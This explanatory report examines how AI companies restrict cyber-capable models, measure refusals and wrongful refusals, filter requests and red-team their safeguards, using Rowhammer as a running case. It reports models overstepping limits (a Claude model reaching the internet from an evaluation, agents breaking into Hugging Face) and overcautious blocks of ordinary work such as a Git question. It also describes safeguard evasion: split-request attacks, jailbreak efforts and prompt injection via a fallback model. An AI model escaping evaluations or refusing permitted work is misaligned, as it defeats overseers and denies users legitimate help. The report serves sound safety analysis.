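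OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, three days after announcing it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the Preparedness Framework covers how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. The two decisions are therefore compatible, but preventing misuse depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets its users.

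### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, whose hand-picked members included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*). In August, Anthropic announced that the newer Mythos 5 was available in a product called Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The company also promised to expand its verification programme and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

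Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the expanded programme's three tiers as of 6 October. The tiers change the safeguards on Anthropic's existing models, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separate model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, offensive tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
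| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | No set target |

Individuals must show government identification, may have to take a live selfie, and can get only Defense Access. That tier includes validating vulnerabilities, so it might cover checking whether a known Rowhammer attack works on their own memory. Developing a new exploit requires Red Team Access, which an independent researcher can't get alone. The guide doesn't explain where validation ends and exploit development begins, and testing for a Rowhammer vulnerability is often the first half of an exploit.

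A penetration testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, a recognised accreditation, or membership of certain security bodies. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, needs proof of a security programme, evidence of the team's skill, and advance authorisation for every test. The organisation must also confirm that it does background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A large memory maker or cloud operator could probably meet these conditions.

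University laboratories have a harder time qualifying for Red Team Access, even though they have done much of the published work on Rowhammer. Universities can apply as organisations, but the guide's examples are company red teams, testing firms and government teams. Small groups of academics who study computer memory don't clearly fit any of these categories.

An organisation verified to use the model on its own products needs separate approval to do work for customers, such as testing their servers. It can offer a service in which its own staff run the model and review what the customer receives, but Anthropic wasn't yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model directly.

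Some restrictions apply to every tier, including a ban on denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. The ban could hinder legitimate memory research. In the Microsoft-led Rowhammer study, for example, one of the agents' goals was to delay the memory controller. The guide doesn't make clear whether someone could run that test on their own machine.

Anthropic also keeps the data of everyone in the programme to check for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. A chip maker might therefore hesitate to send Anthropic details of an unreleased defence.

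### Should models refuse more or less?

Defenders have reason to resent broad refusals. An attacker can lie about their purpose, try another company's model or use one they have downloaded, while a defender who follows the rules has to wait for approval. SecurityBrief US quotes Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode as saying, "Attackers have never waited for permission". His complaint is reasonable, although he was promoting his company's own verified access to Claude.

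Refusals can also burden people who aren't doing security work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude about settings in Git, a common tool for managing code, and having the request blocked as cyber content. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such blocks happen.

Selective access also gives AI companies a lot of power over their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models, along with talent, data and infrastructure, now affects which security companies have an advantage. A researcher who criticises a company might worry about losing access to its model, whether or not the company would do that. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* calls for wide access to defensive tools, but only among "trusted actors", so someone has to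 decide who qualifies.

Broad refusal is easier to justify for memory exploits than for most software exploits. When a model finds a software flaw, the defender can often fix it before an attacker learns about it. A cloud operator that discovers a Rowhammer weakness may have to accept slower memory or wait years for replacement hardware. If the model helps attackers and defenders equally, the attackers could have the advantage for much of that time. Few people need to develop new Rowhammer attacks, so it is also more practical to check them individually than to check everyone who writes software.

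The evidence on real attackers is too old to settle the argument. In October 2025, Nimmo wrote that OpenAI was seeing attackers use AI to speed up familiar methods rather than gain new offensive abilities. This observation predates Mythos Preview and Astra, and it covers only the misuse that OpenAI noticed.

The best guide to which requests a model should refuse is how far it is ahead of models anyone can download. The gap may be small for a known Spectre attack, since the open-weight Qwen3-Coder usually succeeded when using uGen, a system whose code and notes are public. Refusing to reproduce the same demonstration would inconvenience researchers and barely slow an attacker. The gap was much larger for software exploits in ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview did far better than GLM-5.1, so a refusal by the stronger model could prevent a real attack.

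Nobody has published the same comparison for Rowhammer. Until someone does, it seems reasonable for models to explain the attack to anyone and help owners use the public test tools, but to help only verified users develop attacks on new memory. Those users should include academic memory researchers. A company could verify them by their publications, their university's confirmation and the machines in their laboratory, without requiring them to resemble a commercial testing firm.

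## Check whether the safeguards work

Once a company has decided which requests its model should refuse, it needs to measure how often the model answers prohibited requests, how often it refuses legitimate ones, and whether its answers would help an attacker. A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. A model that refuses everything never answers a prohibited request, but it is useless to defenders. A model that answers everything may be harmless if its exploits don't work. For an attacker's requests, two of the measures combine:

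share of malicious requests that yield a working exploit = share answered × share of those answers that work

### From useless answers to working exploits

In early 2025 the share of answers that worked could still be zero. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, asked five models to write exploits for exercises from a public course on software security. Another language model pressed each one for improvements, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4o cooperated in 97 per cent of its responses and GPT-4o-mini in 96 per cent, about the same as two "uncensored" open-weight models. Llama 3 cooperated in only 27 per cent. (The abstract names GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the OpenAI models in the experiment were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.)

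No model solved any of the five exercises after the team renamed the variables and functions in the vulnerable programs, though some had apparently solved two of the originals. Renaming doesn't change how a program works, so those models were probably remembering the course or relying on helpful names. GPT-4o usually made only one or two mistakes per attempt, which Jin and colleagues took to mean that better models might succeed. The models only exchanged text, so they couldn't learn from running their code.

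By 2026, AI companies could no longer rely much on models being unable to write software exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports a test on old flaws in the Firefox browser. With its safeguards off, the model wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, though it started from known crashes and the test left out some of the browser's defences. If nearly every attempt succeeds, the risk depends almost entirely on how often the model complies with such requests.

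### What the refusal figures cover

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains an early form of refusal reporting. Grok 4 answered 0.00 of several thousand clearly harmful requests, a rounded share that could mean up to five answers per thousand. On a separate set of harmful tasks for agents, the share was 0.14, so a model that refuses almost all harmful requests in a chat may still carry out harmful tasks when it has tools. xAI also wrote that the model refused only requests with a clear intent to harm, but didn't report how often it refused legitimate requests by mistake.

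In September 2026, Anthropic published how often Fable 5.1 responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Its general test covers 16 subjects in seven languages. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before a user's message. Without one, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, it gave a harmless response to 99.53 per cent of harmful requests and refused 0.34 per cent of legitimate ones. The system prompt therefore prevented about 49 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests and added about three wrongful refusals per thousand legitimate ones.

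We can learn little about exploits from that test, because questions about illegal drugs account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5. In a smaller but more relevant test, Anthropic gave its models coding tools and 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 requests they should help with, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each request ten times on every model.

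| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Mythos 5.1 complied with a malicious request in about 59 of 610 attempts. Those attempts aren't independent, because the test repeated the same 61 requests. If the model treated each request the same way every time, there would be only 61 independent results, and the 95 per cent interval for its compliance rate would run from roughly 4 to 20 per cent.

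Opus 5 was the most helpful model in the table and the worst at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a stronger version of the same pattern. Of the models the company compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious ones at the lowest. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, since Mythos 5 refused malicious requests as often as Sonnet 5 and was more helpful.

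Newer models don't necessarily do better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noted that the harmful-request scores slipped somewhat in the next version, released in November 2026. He wasn't worried, because most scores were still very high and he suspected that the marking scheme, not the model, was often wrong. If he is correct, some of the "errors" in these tests are disagreements about policy.

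### What the filters add

All the Claude figures so far are for the model without the misuse classifiers that run alongside it in the public product. The zero rate of wrongful refusals therefore excludes blocks by those classifiers, which are the ones users are most likely to encounter.

Fable 5.1's cyber filter has two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A separate language model then examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's products, when the filter blocks something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

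The filter got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples. It blocked much less defensive coding work than Fable 5's filter, though more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because the model was so capable, and accepted that the filter would stop some harmless work.

Anthropic's own benchmark table partly measures how much safeguards interfere with harmless work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a gap between their scores mostly reflects their safeguards. The blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A footnote attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to security.

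Anthropic has since loosened the filter. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop could reflect fewer mistaken blocks or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would suggest mostly fewer mistaken blocks, but this is the company's own assessment.

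Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, a search Anthropic considers more useful to attackers. Firmware researchers may benefit less than other defenders, since people checking a device they own may have only the compiled firmware.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when very few requests are malicious. In this invented example, a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 that are not malicious.

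| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9 per cent, are correct. That share would still be about 9 per cent if the classifier caught 99 per cent of malicious requests. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to 49 per cent.

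The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common malicious requests are. With the same classifier, 49 per cent of flags would be correct if one request in a hundred were malicious, but fewer than 1 per cent if it were one in ten thousand. A company doesn't know the true rate of malicious requests and can't find it just by counting flags.

Blocking flagged requests can still make sense when nine flags in ten are wrong. In the earlier invented example of refusals, the expected damage was $7 per request, too little to justify a refusal that cost an honest user $100. Under the same assumptions, the expected damage per flagged request is about $608, while blocking the request has an expected cost to honest users of about $91. Sending the request to an older model instead should cost them less.

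One flag isn't enough evidence to close an account, because a mistake would cost an honest user far more than $100. Two flags would be much better evidence if they were independent. In this example, someone flagged on two requests out of two would have about a 90 per cent chance of being malicious. But a memory researcher who works on Rowhammer every day could trigger the same false flag repeatedly, and a count of flags would make that person look like one of the most suspicious users on the service.

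A human reviewer could notice the difference, but at five minutes per flag, reviewing every flag in the example would take about 912 hours, or 23 weeks for one full-time reviewer. The user won't wait that long for an answer, and a reviewer who sees ten false flags for every real one may start to dismiss them all.

A second automated check reduces the work of human review. If it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, people have 1,854 flags to review, of which 46 per cent are correct, and the work falls to about 155 hours. But the company then misses 145 malicious requests instead of 50, and the second check will be less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Companies can reserve human review for accounts with a worrying pattern and for researchers who appeal, since neither decision has to be as fast as a chat reply.

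### Results under deliberate attack

People who want a prohibited answer will try to get around the safeguards, so testing with only ordinary requests makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. Anthropic and three outside organisations tried to bypass Fable 5.1's safeguards before its release.

In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker can send up to 400 requests per task. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal, such as exploiting a known software flaw. This is better than grading the text of the answers because it measures whether they helped the attacker. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5.

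| Outside tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | 24 vulnerable code files | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

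In four Trajectory Labs sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. It concluded that getting past the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and found no method that was easy to find, easy to use and effective across many dangerous tasks.

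These results are encouraging, but 74 hours is less than two weeks of work for one person, and a well-funded group could spend months. Gray Swan's failure on all 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.6 per cent. Anthropic's own test also had no category for hardware attacks. A filter could detect ransomware reliably and still miss Rowhammer code, which looks much more like an ordinary memory test.

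Anthropic also concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because the filter sent Anthropic's cyber tests to Opus 4.8 so consistently. This only compares two language models, and Opus 4.8 may itself add quite a lot for someone who has never used one.

The fallback may also make prompt injection attacks more likely to succeed. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. In one coding test, the attacks succeeded 9.77 per cent of the time when the filter had passed the request to Opus 4.8, and never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic found almost no difference between the models on another benchmark. Still, a company should test the whole product, because a filter meant to stop malicious users could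 leave honest ones with a model that is easier to attack.

### What refusals cannot reach

Refusals have no effect on attack code already public, including the Rowhammer test tools and uGen's expert notes. They are also much weaker against requests that look harmless one at a time. Suppose a malicious project consists of five requests that each look like ordinary programming. The classifier in the invented example would flag each one at the 1 per cent rate for ordinary requests, so there is a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) that it would flag none of them.

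An attacker who divides a hardware attack into separate requests has to know what its parts are, judge whether each one works and put them together. A novice can't do that, but a skilled programmer might, and the invented example of uplift suggested that skilled people could gain most from coding help. Tightening the filter enough to catch these requests would also block people who write memory tests and measure processor speed. Reviewing an account's whole history is a better defence, as long as the attacker uses only one account.

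Open-weight models are a larger gap in the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

| Open-weight model | Shorter cyber tasks | The Last Ones, a simulated company network |
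|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to models released 4 months earlier | Similar to a model released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to a model released 5 months earlier | Worse than a model released 7 months earlier |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best of its time. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated both models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability.

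The models' safeguards rarely interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI could still test it. Even good refusal training gives little lasting protection in an open-weight model, because users can often remove it. A long attempt on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two older Claude models. Cheap attempts matter less for Rowhammer, where the attacker also needs time on suitable hardware.

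AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The result therefore doesn't show that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview seven months after its release. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together, and its safeguards didn't block exploit development.

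AISI also warns against extending its estimate to other capabilities, because it tested only cyber skills. Similar caution applies to hardware attacks, even though they are a kind of cyberattack, because AISI describes no task that involves causing bit flips or measuring a processor. The lag for Rowhammer code could be much longer than 4 months, or shorter if even the best closed models do badly at it.

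A lag of several months gives defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use similar models without safeguards. The lag helps less against Rowhammer, because replacing vulnerable memory takes much longer.

### Evidence of real misuse

AI companies have caught people trying to misuse their models. *Security*, a list of Anthropic's security posts, describes a September 2026 report with case studies of malicious operations that the company had disrupted over eight months. The two-sentence description doesn't mention exploit development or hardware, but the report itself may include such cases.

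Models attacked real systems in 2026 during their developers' own tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet from an evaluation and accessed real systems in three cases. These incidents show that a model can compromise a system outside a test environment, but not that criminals are using models to do it. None of the incidents is known to have involved a hardware-level exploit.

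Nor is there a confirmed case of Rowhammer in a real attack, with or without a model's help. How much this absence proves depends on how likely anyone would be to notice and report a case. If there had been *n* independent cases, and each had a chance *d* of becoming public, then:

chance of no public reports = (1 − *d*)^*n*

Suppose, again with an invented number, that one case in twenty becomes public. The chance that none became public would be 60 per cent if there were ten cases, but less than 1 per cent if there were a hundred. A lack of public cases would then be good evidence against widespread use, but would do little to rule out a few careful attackers.

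The real chance of a report could be well below one in twenty, because someone has to realise that a memory fault was an attack, connect the attack to a language model and decide to publish it. An AI company sees only how people use its own service, so it misses anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. An intelligence agency that found a working attack would have good reason to keep it secret. The cases might not be independent either, since a technique that leaves no obvious trace would stay hidden every time.

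Better evidence would probably need records from more than one organisation. An AI company can search its logs for users who worked on Rowhammer code, but it can't see what happened when they ran it. A cloud operator can see unusual memory errors on its servers, but it can't tell who wrote the program that caused them or whether a model helped.
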